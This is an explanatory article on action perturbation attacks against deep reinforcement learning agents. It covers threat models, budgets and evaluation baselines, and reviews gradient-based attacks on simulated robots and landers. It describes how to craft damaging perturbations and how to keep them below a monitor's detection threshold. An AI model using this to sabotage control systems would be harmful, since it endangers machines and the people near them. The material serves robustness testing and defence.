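# Action perturbation attacks on deep reinforcement learning agents

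## How a small interference can lead an agent into trouble

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The program is the *agent*, and everything it interacts with is its *environment*. In *deep* reinforcement learning, a neural network makes the decisions. Such networks have played Go and several Atari video games at a superhuman level, and they control robot arms and simulated walking machines.

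An action perturbation attack changes an agent's actions after the trained network has chosen them, without altering the network itself. For example, a command to steer three degrees left might reach the wheels as four degrees, or a game-playing agent's "up" might reach the game as "down". One such change may do almost no damage by itself, but it can put the agent in a situation it would not otherwise have reached. A network that scores well in the situations it usually encounters may score badly in that one. An adversary can also lead the agent into such situations by playing against it or by rearranging its surroundings.

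### States, actions, rewards and values

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook, describes the interaction between an agent and its environment as a loop. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation and picks an action. One step later, it receives a number, the reward, and enters a new situation. In one example, the agent pushes a cart back and forth along a track to keep a pole hinged to the cart from falling over.

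The *state* is a complete description of the situation, which here means the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent. A single photograph of the cart shows the pole's angle but not how fast it is tipping. The *action* is the push. The *reward* could be +1 for every step on which the pole stays up. A *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. "Push towards the side the pole leans to" would be a crude policy for the cart. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

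An agent's actions can be discrete or continuous. Discrete actions come from a finite list. The can-collecting robot in Sutton and Barto's chapter, for example, can search, wait or recharge. Continuous actions are real numbers, such as the voltages sent to a robot arm's motors. OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an online introduction to the field, notes that some families of learning algorithms work directly with only one kind of action. An adversary can change a continuous action slightly, for example by shifting a voltage by one per cent, but it can only replace a discrete action such as "recharge" with another on the list.

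The *return* is the sum of rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. For the cart, it is the number of steps until the pole falls. Many methods discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return becomes r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ = 0.9, the eleventh reward is weighted about a third as heavily as the first.

The *value* of a state, written V^π(s), is the return the agent can expect from that state under a given policy π. Under a competent policy, the value is high when the pole is upright and still, and low when the pole is leaning hard and the cart is at the end of its track. V*(s) is the value under the best possible policy. Q^π(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a, whatever the policy would have picked, and then follows π, which makes it the natural measure of a single altered action.

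The two quantities fit together in a short equation:

Q^π(s, a) = expected reward now + γ × expected V^π(next state)

In an example from Sutton and Barto, the discounted value of the next state matters a good deal. An agent moves at random over a five-by-five grid, with a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for each attempt to step off the edge. Leaving square A earns a reward of 10 but moves the agent to a square on the bottom row, which is worth −1.3 because the edge is so close. Square A is therefore worth 10 − 0.9 × 1.3, or about 8.8. Leaving square B earns only 5 but moves the agent to a square worth 0.4, so B is worth slightly more than its immediate reward.

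### Where an adversary can act

The *victim policy* is the trained policy under attack, and its weights stay fixed throughout. The action it picks is the *nominal action*. At time t, the environment takes the state s(t) and an action and produces the next state s(t+1), which the victim uses to pick its next action. An adversary can interfere with this loop at three points.

- **The action on its way to the environment.** The victim picks a push of 5 newtons and the cart receives 4. This is an *action perturbation*. With continuous actions the adversary adds a small change δ to the nominal action a, and the environment receives a + δ; with discrete actions it substitutes another action. In engineering systems, as Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019), in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out, the actions correspond to actuators that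 someone can physically manipulate.
- **Another agent.** In a game of Pong the opponent decides where the ball comes back. Its moves help to determine the victim's next state, although it never touches the victim's own commands.
- **The environment's layout or physics.** Someone shortens the track, lengthens the pole or changes the friction, and the same push now has a different result.

In all three cases, the interference changes the agent's actual state at the next step. A tester has to set limits beforehand on how much the adversary may change and how much information it has about the victim.

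An altered action can be hard to distinguish from altered physics. Sutton and Barto treat a robot's motors and sensors as part of the environment, because they consider anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily to be outside it. A weak motor could then count as either. A workable convention is to call it an action perturbation when someone changes individual commands after they leave the policy, and a change to the physics when someone fits a motor that delivers less torque for the whole episode.

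An *observation perturbation* changes what the policy receives but not the true state. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) gave the standard demonstration in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They trained policies for four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with three learning algorithms, then altered the images the trained policies received. For each image, they calculated which way to shift each pixel to push the policy away from its preferred action, and shifted every pixel by the same tiny amount. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.001 per pixel cut the score by half or more in many cases. This shift is smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so the altered and original images look identical once stored in that format.

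All three algorithms produced vulnerable policies. The most vulnerable tended to come from DQN, which learns Q-values and always takes the action with the highest one. The attack also worked, though less strongly, when Huang and colleagues calculated the shifts on a different policy for the same game, so an adversary did not need the victim's weights.

In their Pong example, the attack leaves the ball's position unchanged but gives the policy a misleading image, so the policy picks the wrong move and misses. The true state changes only afterwards, through the action the policy chose. An action perturbation changes the state first, and the victim then receives an accurate observation of it, so if the victim still fails, better sensors will not help. Many authors, including Lee and colleagues, call observation attacks "state-space" attacks, which obscures this distinction.

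Surveys divide the field more finely. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies as targets. Ilahi, Usama and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort attacks by the part of the decision process they target, and also separate attacks during training from attacks on the finished policy. Reward tampering mostly happens during training, because a policy with fixed weights no longer learns from its rewards, so falsifying them doesn't change how it acts.

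Research on attacking trained policies began with observations. Huang and colleagues described their 2017 work as the first to attack a reinforcement learning agent with adversarial examples at test time, and other observation attacks followed. Around 2019, researchers turned to actions and opponents. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor published a way to train policies against altered actions, Lee and colleagues published attacks on the actions of trained policies, and *Adversarial Policies* attacked the victim through another agent in its environment. Of the six earlier methods that Lee and colleagues tabulated, five attacked observations and only that of Tessler, Efroni and Mannor attacked actions. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) cites all three of the 2019 works.

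### Immediate harm and steering

Suppose an agent normally collects 20 points from its current state to the end of the episode, and an adversary can interfere once, in one of two ways. The first takes away 2 points immediately but doesn't affect later rewards, so the agent finishes with 18. The second takes away nothing immediately but leaves the agent in a state from which it collects only 12. An adversary that considers only the immediate reward picks the first option and reduces the agent's total by 2 points instead of 8.

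The first option is immediate harm, which lowers the first part of Q in the equation above. The second is *steering*, in which the interference does its damage through the state it leads to, lowering the second part of Q. Sutton and Barto warn that an agent that maximises immediate reward can lose access to later reward. Similarly, an adversary that minimises immediate reward can lose chances to do harm later.

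With a discount factor γ, the two totals become 20γ − 2 and 12γ, so steering is the stronger attack whenever γ exceeds 0.25. This includes commonly used values such as 0.99.

The word *myopic* has two meanings here. Sutton and Barto use it for an agent with γ = 0, which maximizes only the next reward. The attack of Lee and colleagues is "myopic" because it chooses each perturbation separately, without planning the ones that come after. Its objective still includes the rewards up to the end of the episode, so it can in principle find the steering option in the example.

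Steering is also harder to notice. An operator who watches the rewards sees nothing unusual at the moment of the interference, and the adversary may have stopped by the time the score drops. Inspecting the actions may not help either, because, as Ilahi and colleagues observe, one cannot distinguish an action the agent intended from one the adversary forced on it. Only a separate test can determine whether the figure of 12 is the most any policy would collect from that state or the victim is handling the state badly.

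### How small errors build up

Most attacks interfere more than once. Let e(t) be the distance between the state the agent is in at step t and the state it would have been in without interference. Each step multiplies the existing distance by a factor L, and the adversary adds another 0.1:

e(t+1) = L·e(t) + 0.1, starting from e(0) = 0

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1.0 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
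| 20 | 0.88 | 2.0 | 5.7 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 3.0 | 16.4 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 5.0 | 116.4 |

In both columns, the adversary adds the same amount of error at each step. With L = 0.9, the error levels off just below 1, because at that size each step removes as much as the adversary adds. With L = 1.1, it exceeds 116 after 50 steps.

The timing of the pushes also matters. At L = 1.1, the first ten account for about 72 of the 116 units of error at step 50, but at L = 0.9 they contribute only about 0.01. To cause the largest error at step 50, an adversary limited to a few pushes should make them early when L = 1.1 and late when L = 0.9.

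L depends on both the policy and the environment. For example, in the system x′ = 0.5x + a, where x is the distance from the desired position and a is the action, the distance halves at every step if nobody acts. The policy a = −x gives x′ = −0.5x, so errors still shrink. If the effect of the control is reversed, so that x′ = 0.5x − a, the system is just as stable when left alone, but the same policy gives x′ = 1.5x and every error grows by half at each step. The policy a = +x would work in the reversed system but fail in the original one. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that there are pairs of systems, both strongly stable on their own, in which each system has a policy that stabilises it but destabilises the other.

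Their definition of stability applies directly to action perturbations, since it concerns a system that receives the policy's action plus an extra input u. If the policy and environment together meet the definition, after t steps two runs from the same start differ by at most the sum of all past differences in u, each multiplied by a constant C and by a factor ρ < 1 for every step since. If an adversary adds at most b per step, the error can never exceed C·b/(1 − ρ), whatever inputs it chooses. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and b = 0.1, the limit is 1, which is where the L = 0.9 column ends up. It is hard to establish that a given policy meets the definition, and Simchowitz and colleagues say it is unclear how to ensure this when the dynamics are unknown.

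The policy's own mistakes can also make the error grow. In imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's demonstrations, small errors carry the robot into states that the expert seldom visited, and there the policy errs again. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes this as compounding error. In the equation, the added 0.1 would then grow with e, which has the same effect as a larger L. Simchowitz and colleagues showed this in simulation on a system that was stable by itself. A policy that copied an expert accumulated error over time, while purely random inputs did more damage at first but the error then settled. This applies only partly to reinforcement learning, because an agent that learns by trial and error has practised on at least some of its own mistakes.

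Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured the growth rate in policies trained with three reinforcement learning algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3) on seven simulated control tasks. They moved the starting state by 0.0001 and tracked how fast the disturbed and undisturbed runs separated over 1,000 steps. Their measure, the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ, is the average logarithmic growth per step, so L is roughly e^λ. An L of 1.1 corresponds to λ ≈ 0.095.

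With no control, the exponent λ was zero on every task. On the simple tasks, a point mass and a cart with a pole, SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents, so a small displacement died out, while Dreamer V3 produced positive ones. On the walking and running tasks, all three algorithms produced positive exponents. Dreamer V3's values ranged from 0.015 for swinging up the pole to 0.169 for keeping a two-legged walker upright. At a constant rate, a tiny displacement would roughly double over 50 steps at the lowest value and grow about 4,600-fold at the highest.

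The exponent describes how very small differences grow. In the cases Young and Pugeault call chaotic, the runs stay within a bounded region, so a real error eventually stops growing, while in the equation it would keep growing. A different state is also not necessarily a worse one. On the point mass and the cart, rewards converged again even where the states under Dreamer V3 did not.

Rewards also diverged on the walking and running tasks. In one case, Young and Pugeault changed the torso angle of a walker under SAC control by at most 0.0005 degrees. The runs separated markedly after about 50 steps, and their total rewards differed widely. They argue that an adversary could exploit this by injecting repeated perturbations to keep the agent on its worst trajectories. Their experiments used single displacements and random noise, so they do not measure how much more damage an adversary would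 do by choosing the direction of each perturbation.

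## Deciding what the adversary may do

An adversary with full control of every motor can ruin almost any policy, so the tester has to set the adversary's limits before running a test. This means deciding five things: where the adversary acts, what it knows, what its goal is, how much it may change, and whether the victim can notice. These choices determine what the result means, so they should be based on the situation the tester is worried about.

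### Starting from a real situation

| Situation | What the adversary alters | What it knows | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator fault | Commands, often by a constant offset | Nothing | Size of the fault, number of motors affected |
| Tampered commands | Commands, freely at each step | Possibly everything, including the weights | Its equipment, and its wish to stay hidden |
| Simulator mismatch | The physics, for a whole episode | Nothing | The measured gap between simulator and machine |
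| Hostile opponent | Its own moves | What it sees in play, perhaps over many games | The rules of the game |

In the first three situations, the machine may do something other than what the policy commanded. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists control errors, the gap between simulation and reality, outside disturbances and deliberate attacks as causes. It models all of these as a perturbation of limited size that an adversary chooses at every step.

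A worst-case adversary is realistic for tampering but pessimistic for a worn gear, which does not always slip in the most harmful direction. It can still be useful for testing wear because nobody knows in advance which way the gear will slip, and the worst case covers every possibility. But it also covers a push that reverses direction at every step, which wear is unlikely to produce. A tester who cares only about wear gets a more useful answer by allowing one constant offset per episode and searching for the worst one.

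A wrong physical constant in the simulator lasts for the whole episode, so changing the constant usually models this error more faithfully than changing commands. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for robustness tests, has an "action-disruptor" for inaccurate execution and malfunctions and a separate "environment-disruptor" for changed physics or surroundings.

### Knowledge, aims and stealth

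Lee and colleagues assume an adversary that can alter the action stream, has the victim's weights, and has a copy of the training environment in which to simulate ahead. Few real intruders would have all three advantages. The reason to assume them is that a better-informed adversary can do everything a worse-informed one can, so its worst attack is at least as damaging. A black-box test measures only what an adversary can do by watching or querying the victim, and the attack budget should then include the number of queries.

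If the policy picks its actions partly at random, it also matters whether the adversary sees the action before perturbing it. Suppose a car must steer at least 0.2 to either side to clear an obstacle, and its policy steers 0.3 left or 0.3 right with equal probability. An adversary that can shift the steering by up to 0.2 either way and sees the choice can reduce it to 0.1, so the car always crashes. An adversary that must choose its shift beforehand can cause a crash only half the time. Nie and colleagues define an adversary that sees the state but not the sampled action, while Lee and colleagues' adversary starts from the nominal action.

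The adversary usually aims to minimise the agent's return, but a serious failure can leave the return almost unchanged. In *OmniPiano*, a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) added small random errors to the observations of two agents controlling four hands. The reward hardly changed, but a score for pressing the right keys fell from about 0.29 to 0.15. An adversary that only minimises return gains little by causing such a failure. If the tester is worried about a particular outcome, such as a robot arm entering the space where people stand, a targeted attack that rewards the adversary for causing that outcome is the better test.

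Lee and colleagues assume that the victim has no active defence. Many machines could have one, because a monitor can use joint sensors to compare the commanded movement with the actual one. An adversary that must stay hidden needs a limit based on the machine's ordinary error. Suppose this error is random, with a standard deviation of 0.03. A push of 0.02 is undetectable at any single step. But if the push always points the same way, averaging over 100 steps leaves it at 0.02 while reducing the standard deviation of the random error to 0.003, so the push is nearly seven times as large. A stealth limit should therefore apply to averages over time as well as to single steps.

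Some policies take their own previous action as an input. The tester then has to decide whether to give the policy the action it chose or the perturbed action the environment received, since the perturbed action reveals the interference.

### Budgets

For continuous actions, the commonest budget is a limit b on the size of δ at each step. There are several ways to measure that size when the agent has more than one motor. The l1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, the l2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, and the l∞ norm is the largest single change. With two motors and b = 0.2:

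| Change to motors 1 and 2 | l1 | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 and 0 | 0.20, allowed | 0.20, allowed | 0.20, allowed |
| 0.14 and 0.14 | 0.28, forbidden | 0.198, allowed | 0.14, allowed |
| 0.20 and 0.20 | 0.40, forbidden | 0.283, forbidden | 0.20, allowed |

The norm also affects the best attack. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and a change to motor 1 does three times as much harm per unit as a change to motor 2. Under an l1 limit, the best attack changes only motor 1, by 0.2. Under an l2 limit it changes the motors by about 0.19 and 0.06, and under an l∞ limit by 0.2 each. The gap between the norms widens with the number of motors. An adversary that changes eight motors equally can change each by 0.2 under the l∞ limit, 0.07 under l2 and 0.025 under l1.

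An l∞ limit suits faults that affect each motor separately. An l1 limit suits a shared allowance that the adversary divides among the motors. An l2 limit suits a shared allowance where the amount used grows with the square of each change, as electrical heating does with current.

These numbers can only be interpreted relative to the actuator's range. A change of 0.2 is a fifth of a motor's maximum effort if commands run from −1 to 1, and half of it if they run from −0.4 to 0.4. If one motor is ten times as strong as another, the same limit in newton-metres is ten times as severe for the weaker one. Nie and colleagues avoid this problem by rescaling every action to the range −1 to 1, and their limits on that scale are between 0.15 and 0.3.

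The effect of a perturbation also depends on the range of actions the policy uses. *SafeExplorer* (2026) trained a simulated runner with a recovery controller and added random noise to every action. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.20, about the size of the recovery actions, the average reward was 1,863, compared with 4,609 without noise. Clipping can weaken an attack. If a motor is already at its maximum and the controller clips commands to the permitted range, pushing it further has no effect, so the adversary has less room than b allows when a policy often runs its motors at their maximum.

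Other budgets limit interference over time:

- **A total B over a window of H steps.** This lets the adversary save its effort for the moments that matter. Without a separate limit b, it could spend all of B in one step.
- **A number of replaced actions.** This is the natural budget for discrete actions, where "up" is no nearer to "down" than to "fire". It works for continuous ones as well. *Learning Robust Execution in Robotic Manipulation with Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaced a robot arm's actions with random noise for five consecutive steps, once per episode at a random time.
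- **A probability of replacement.** At each step, chance decides whether the adversary's action takes the place of the victim's, as in the probabilistic formulation of Tessler, Efroni and Mannor; their noisy formulation blends the two actions instead.

A fixed probability of replacing each action and a fixed budget of replacements can produce similar numbers of replaced actions but differ greatly in strength. Over 1,000 steps, a 10 per cent probability replaces about 100 actions at random, whereas an adversary with a budget of 100 can choose the steps where replacement does the most damage.

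### The adversary's own decision problem

Because the victim's weights are fixed, the adversary can treat the victim as part of its environment, which makes the attack an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The adversary sees the state s and picks a perturbation δ. The victim picks its action a as usual, and the environment receives a + δ and moves to a new state. The adversary's reward is the negative of the victim's, so maximising its own return minimises the victim's.

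Let W(s) be the return the victim can expect from state s against the most harmful adversary the rules permit. With a limit b on each step,

W(s) = the minimum, over all δ of size at most b, of the expected value of [reward for a + δ + γ × W(next state)]

One can compute W by applying the right-hand side repeatedly to any initial guess. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, they differ by at most γd after one update, because the formula uses W only multiplied by γ, and taking averages and minimums cannot increase the difference. With γ = 0.99, about 460 updates shrink the difference a hundredfold. All guesses therefore converge to the same W, and an adversary that picks the minimising δ in every state achieves it. Nie and colleagues prove the equivalent result for action values.

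The argument requires that γ is below 1, rewards are bounded and some permitted δ attains the minimum. The last condition holds if there are finitely many perturbations, or if the set of perturbations includes its boundary and rewards and dynamics vary continuously with the action. A foot striking the ground can break continuity, and perturbations may then get arbitrarily close to the minimum without reaching it. The adversary's state must also contain everything that affects what happens next, including the contents of the victim's memory if it has one.

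So does the remaining budget, if there is a total. Suppose replacing the victim's action costs it 2 points now or 12 points at the next step. With two replacements left, the adversary should make both. With one left, it should wait. The environment is in the same state in both cases, so an adversary that sees only the environment cannot get both right. The formula becomes

W(s, B) = the minimum, over all δ no larger than b or B, of the expected value of [reward for a + δ + γ × W(next state, B − size of δ)]

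If the budget covers a window of steps, the adversary's state must also include the number of steps left in the window. The look-ahead algorithm of Lee and colleagues tracks both the remaining budget and the remaining steps, reducing them as the attack proceeds and resetting them at the end of each window. Because of the reset, an adversary could use one full budget at the end of a window and another at the start of the next. Limiting the total over any H consecutive steps would prevent this, but the adversary's state would then have to include how much it used at each of the last H − 1 steps.

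### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

W is the victim's worst-case return, the minimum over all permitted adversaries. The return measured under any one of them is therefore an upper bound on W, apart from the sampling error of a finite number of episodes.

Nie and colleagues' results show how loose that bound can be. They trained policies with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, to control Ant, a simulated four-legged walker with eight motors. They then measured the return with no perturbation and under four kinds of action perturbation, each with an l∞ limit of 0.15.

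| Interference at each step | Average return |
|---|---|
| None | 2,964 |
| Random, anywhere within the limit | 2,429 |
| Random direction, always at the limit | 1,876 |
| Minimises Q, assuming no later interference | 540 |
| Minimises Q, assuming the worst interference continues | −114 |

A tester who stopped at the fourth row would have reported a return of 540, but a stronger attack with the same budget reduced it to −114. The worst case may be lower still, because both attacks rely on learned estimates of Q and an approximate search for the minimum.

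The choice of attack can also change which policy looks better. On the same walker, Nie and colleagues compared ordinary TD3 policies to TD3 policies trained with random action noise. Under the weaker Q-based attack, the ordinary policies averaged 3,435 and the noise-trained ones 3,283, a difference well within the error margins. Under the stronger attack, the averages were 719 and 2,130.

A large drop shows that the policy has a weakness within the stated budget, but a small drop may mean either that the policy is robust or that the attack was poor. If stronger attacks also cause only small drops, robustness becomes more likely, but it isn't guaranteed. A guarantee requires a lower bound on W, obtained by proof or, in a small enough problem, by exact calculation.

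A tester can approximate the best adversary by training one with any standard algorithm. Nie and colleagues warn that this takes many extra samples and can be harder than the victim's original task. Lee and colleagues calculated perturbations directly for the same reason, especially where there are many continuous actions.

### The minimum comparisons

**No interference.** Without this run there is no drop to measure. It should use the same starting states as the attacked runs.

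**Random interference with the same budget** separates the harm done by the adversary's choice of direction from the harm that any disturbance of that size would do. Noise drawn uniformly from within an l∞ limit averages only half the permitted size in each motor, whereas an adversary often uses all of it, so the third row of the table is the fairer comparison for size. By that measure, about 1,090 of the 3,080 points lost to the strongest attack came from the size of the perturbations, and the other 1,990 came from the choice of direction. Gaussian noise is harder to match because it has no upper limit. Tests of recoverability need their own matched controls.

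Testing several perturbation budgets helps show where a policy fails, since a single budget may be below that point or far above it. In *SafeExplorer*, the average reward was 4,609 without noise, 4,212 with noise at a standard deviation of 0.05, and 2,813 at 0.10. A test at 0.05 alone would have suggested that noise hardly matters.

Comparisons need several training seeds because two runs that differ only in the seed, which fixes the random numbers used in training, can produce policies of very different quality. In *SafeExplorer*, the reward without noise had a standard deviation of 1,062 across ten seeds. The difference of about 400 points at 0.05 is roughly one standard error, so it could easily be chance, while the difference of 1,800 at 0.10 is nearly four. With three seeds and the same spread, the larger difference would be only about two standard errors.

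Training victims with several seeds helps test a claim about a training method, but not whether one particular policy is safe to deploy. For that, the tester should vary the starting states and, if the adversary is a trained network, the seeds used to train it.

### What the benchmarks fix and leave open

Robust Gymnasium offers more than sixty tasks and a common interface for disturbing observations, rewards, actions and the environment, with Gaussian or uniform noise as the default. Users can apply a disturbance at every step or at intervals, and during training or only afterwards. Disturbance only after training is the relevant setting for a fixed victim. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with a simulated runner, performance fell especially fast when training had not included the disturbance.

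Users of the toolkit choose the strength of the disturbance, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this choice can significantly affect the evaluation. Users also need to check whether the Gaussian's second parameter is a variance or a standard deviation, because the paper describes it as both in different places. If it is a variance, a value of 0.1 means a standard deviation of 0.32.

Any algorithm can also act as the adversary through the interface. The built-in example is a large language model that receives the state and reward and returns a disturbed result. When Gu and colleagues used it to disturb observations, it lowered the reward more than uniform noise from the same range did. However, its prompt also includes an instruction to "improve the learning algorithm's robustness", which is a different aim from finding the worst case. Gu and colleagues typically use three to five seeds,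 while Nie and colleagues use at least ten.

Two benchmarks from 2026 go further in fixing magnitudes. OmniPiano sets action disturbances at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, as Gaussian noise, uniform noise or a constant shift. Xu and colleagues found that disturbing actions and the initial pose of the hands harmed PPO most, while changes to gravity and friction generally did less harm. That ranking depends on the levels chosen for each disturbance, since there is no common scale for comparing a change in gravity with an action error of 0.1.

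*MSK-Bench* (Ou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests controllers for a simulated human body with 416 muscles. It adds Gaussian noise to the actions at scales of 0, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, plots the success rate against the scale and takes the area under the curve. This covers several budgets but reduces them to one number. A policy with success rates of 100, 100, 90, 50 and 10 per cent scores about 74 out of 100, and so does one that succeeds 74 per cent of the time at every scale. The first policy is reliable at small scales but usually fails at the largest, so anyone judging a safety margin needs the curve. *MSK-Bench* also averages the action score with scores for disturbances to observations and muscle strength, which can hide a weakness in any one of them.

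The action disturbances in OmniPiano and MSK-Bench are random draws or constant shifts. Researchers can use them to compare policies under ordinary noise and to run a random baseline for an attack, but a good score on them does not give a lower bound on the worst-case return.

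## Attacking continuous actions

An adversary that can shift a motor command by up to b has infinitely many shifts to choose from at every step, so it has to estimate which direction does the most harm. It can calculate a direction from the victim's network if it has the weights, or learn one by trial and error if it doesn't. Lee and colleagues used the victim's weights in two attacks, one that treats each step separately and one that divides a budget among several steps.

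### One step at a time

In the Myopic Action Space attack, or MAS, the adversary looks at each step t for the perturbation δ that minimises

R(s(t), a(t) + δ) + the sum of the victim's later rewards, with the size of δ at most b

on the assumption that it will leave all later actions alone. Apart from discounting, this quantity is Q^π(s, a + δ).

The adversary does not know the true Q^π, so it uses a *surrogate* that it can compute from the victim's network. For a victim trained with double DQN, a later version of DQN, the surrogate is the Q-function the victim learned. PPO does not learn a Q-function, so for PPO victims Lee and colleagues use the probability density that the policy assigns to each action. They assume that a well-trained policy gives high probability to actions with a high expected return.

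The adversary then computes the surrogate's gradient, which is its slope with respect to each motor command, and moves the nominal action slightly in the direction that lowers the surrogate. If the resulting change is larger than b, the adversary replaces it with the nearest permitted change, an operation called *projection*.

Suppose the victim controls two motors, and the surrogate rises by 2 per unit of the first command and falls by 1 per unit of the second. To lower the surrogate with a step size of 0.2, the adversary would change the commands by −0.4 and +0.2, which has an l2 size of 0.45. If b is 0.3, projection in l2 shrinks both changes in proportion, to −0.27 and +0.13. Projection in l1 subtracts the same amount from both sizes until they add up to 0.3, which leaves −0.25 and +0.05 and so concentrates the attack on the more sensitive motor.

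A small step size can leave much of the adversary's budget b unused. With a step of 0.05, the desired change would be −0.1 and +0.05, which is already within the limit, so projection would leave it unchanged and the adversary would use little more than a third of b. Anyone who runs MAS should record how much of b the attack used, because a weak attack can make a vulnerable policy look robust. Lee and colleagues also describe a variant that takes several gradient steps before projecting.

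### Dividing a budget over a window

The second attack, Look-ahead Action Space or LAS, has a total budget B for a window of H steps. The adversary aims to minimise the return over all the perturbations in the window together, assuming that it stops interfering afterwards. It works with a simulated copy of the environment and the victim:

1. The adversary sets the copy to the real environment's current state.
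2. It runs the copy forward to the end of the window, and at each simulated step it computes an unconstrained perturbation with the same gradient calculation as in MAS.
3. It lists the sizes of these perturbations and projects the list onto the budget B, so that every step in the window receives its own limit.
4. It shrinks each perturbation to fit that step's limit.
5. It applies only the first perturbation to the real victim, subtracts its size from B and shortens the window by one step. Then it plans again from the state that actually resulted.

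Engineers use the same kind of repeated planning in industrial control, because a plan made from a simulation goes out of date as the real system diverges from the simulation.

Step 1 can require a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues had no direct way to copy the environment's state, so they replayed every action since the start of the episode with the same random seed. Over an episode of 1,000 steps, this adds up to about 500,000 replayed steps. A simulator that can save and load its state makes the replay unnecessary.

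In step 3, the choice of norm determines how the adversary distributes the perturbation across the window. Suppose the window has three time steps, the unconstrained perturbations have sizes 3, 1 and 0.5, and B is 2.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Projected in l1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Projected in l2 | 1.87 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 2.81 |
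| Even split | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 |
| l2, after re-planning | 1.87 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 2 |

The l1 projection subtracts 1 from every size and replaces negative results with zero, so the whole budget goes to the first step. The l2 projection multiplies every size by 2/3.20, where 3.20 is the l2 norm of the list. MAS gets the even split if its limit is b = B/H.

The l2 plan adds up to 2.81, more than B, because an l2 limit of 2 does not limit the plain sum to 2. The adversary cannot carry out this plan because step 5 subtracts plain sizes. After it uses 1.87, it has only 0.13 left, which re-planning divides between the last two steps. The last row assumes that the later gradients are the same as in the first plan.

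Re-planning in l2 therefore concentrates the budget at the start of each window, even if every moment is equally good for an attack. With five large, equal perturbations, the adversary uses about 45 per cent of B on the first step, then 28, 16, 8 and 3 per cent. For B = 3, the first perturbation is 1.34, while MAS applies 0.6 at every step. LAS then starts the next window with a full budget, so the victim receives a strong perturbation every five steps.

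### The experiments

Lee and colleagues give the most detail on the PPO victim in Lunar Lander, a simulated task in which a spacecraft must land gently on a pad, using one command for its main engine and another for its side engines. They tested total budgets of B = 3, 4 and 5 over windows of 5 and 10 steps, with ten episodes per condition. MAS had a budget of b = B/H for each step, and the random baseline applied a random perturbation within the same b at every step.

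With B = 3 and H = 5, only LAS clearly reduced the rewards. With B = 5, MAS had a visible effect and LAS had a severe one. Attacks with a ten-step window were generally milder because the same total budget was spread over twice as many steps.

The supplementary experiments extend the comparison to a double DQN victim on Lunar Lander, both kinds of victim on Bipedal Walker (a two-legged robot with four joint motors), and PPO victims on the Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator. LAS was generally the stronger attack, but its lead varied. On Half-Cheetah, MAS lowered the whole distribution of rewards even at B = 2. On Hopper and Walker, MAS lowered the median reward and widened the spread, since the attack did not affect some episodes. LAS's advantage over MAS grew more slowly as budgets increased, and with a five-step window it eventually stopped growing.

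These results are box plots of ten episodes each, so they support a ranking better than an estimate of how much LAS adds. They also don't show why LAS is stronger. The random baseline matches the size of MAS perturbations, but no baseline matches the larger ones that LAS can make. That size could matter a great deal on Lunar Lander. In the standard version of the task, the main engine fires only when its command is above 0, and the side engines ignore commands between −0.5 and 0.5. A shift of 1.34 can therefore switch an engine on or off in many situations where a shift of 0.6 can't. A control for this would copy the size of each LAS perturbation but pick its direction at random.

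Attacks on the double DQN victims did more damage than attacks on the PPO victims. Lee and colleagues suggest that PPO's random choice of actions during training made its policies more tolerant of disturbance. That is plausible, but the attacks on the two kinds of victim also used different surrogates, and a better surrogate for the double DQN victims would produce the same difference.

Spreading the budget over time usually worked better than concentrating it. Under l1 projection over time, the adversary made a few strong perturbations with gaps between them. On Lunar Lander these tended to switch off the vertical thrusters, but the victim could often fire them again before it hit the ground. Under l2 projection the interference never stopped, so the victim could not return to its usual course. The PPO victim on Bipedal Walker was an exception. It had learned to bend one knee and drag itself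 along with the other, a stable gait that was hard for either attack to disrupt.

### The lander that took off again

Lee and colleagues also recorded which actuator the adversary attacked. With B = 4 and H = 5 on Lunar Lander, the adversary perturbed the PPO victim's up-down command more than its left-right command in every episode but one. After step 270 of the first episode, it attacked only the up-down command. The lander had already touched down by then, but it lifted off again and hovered until the episode ended, burning fuel and losing reward.

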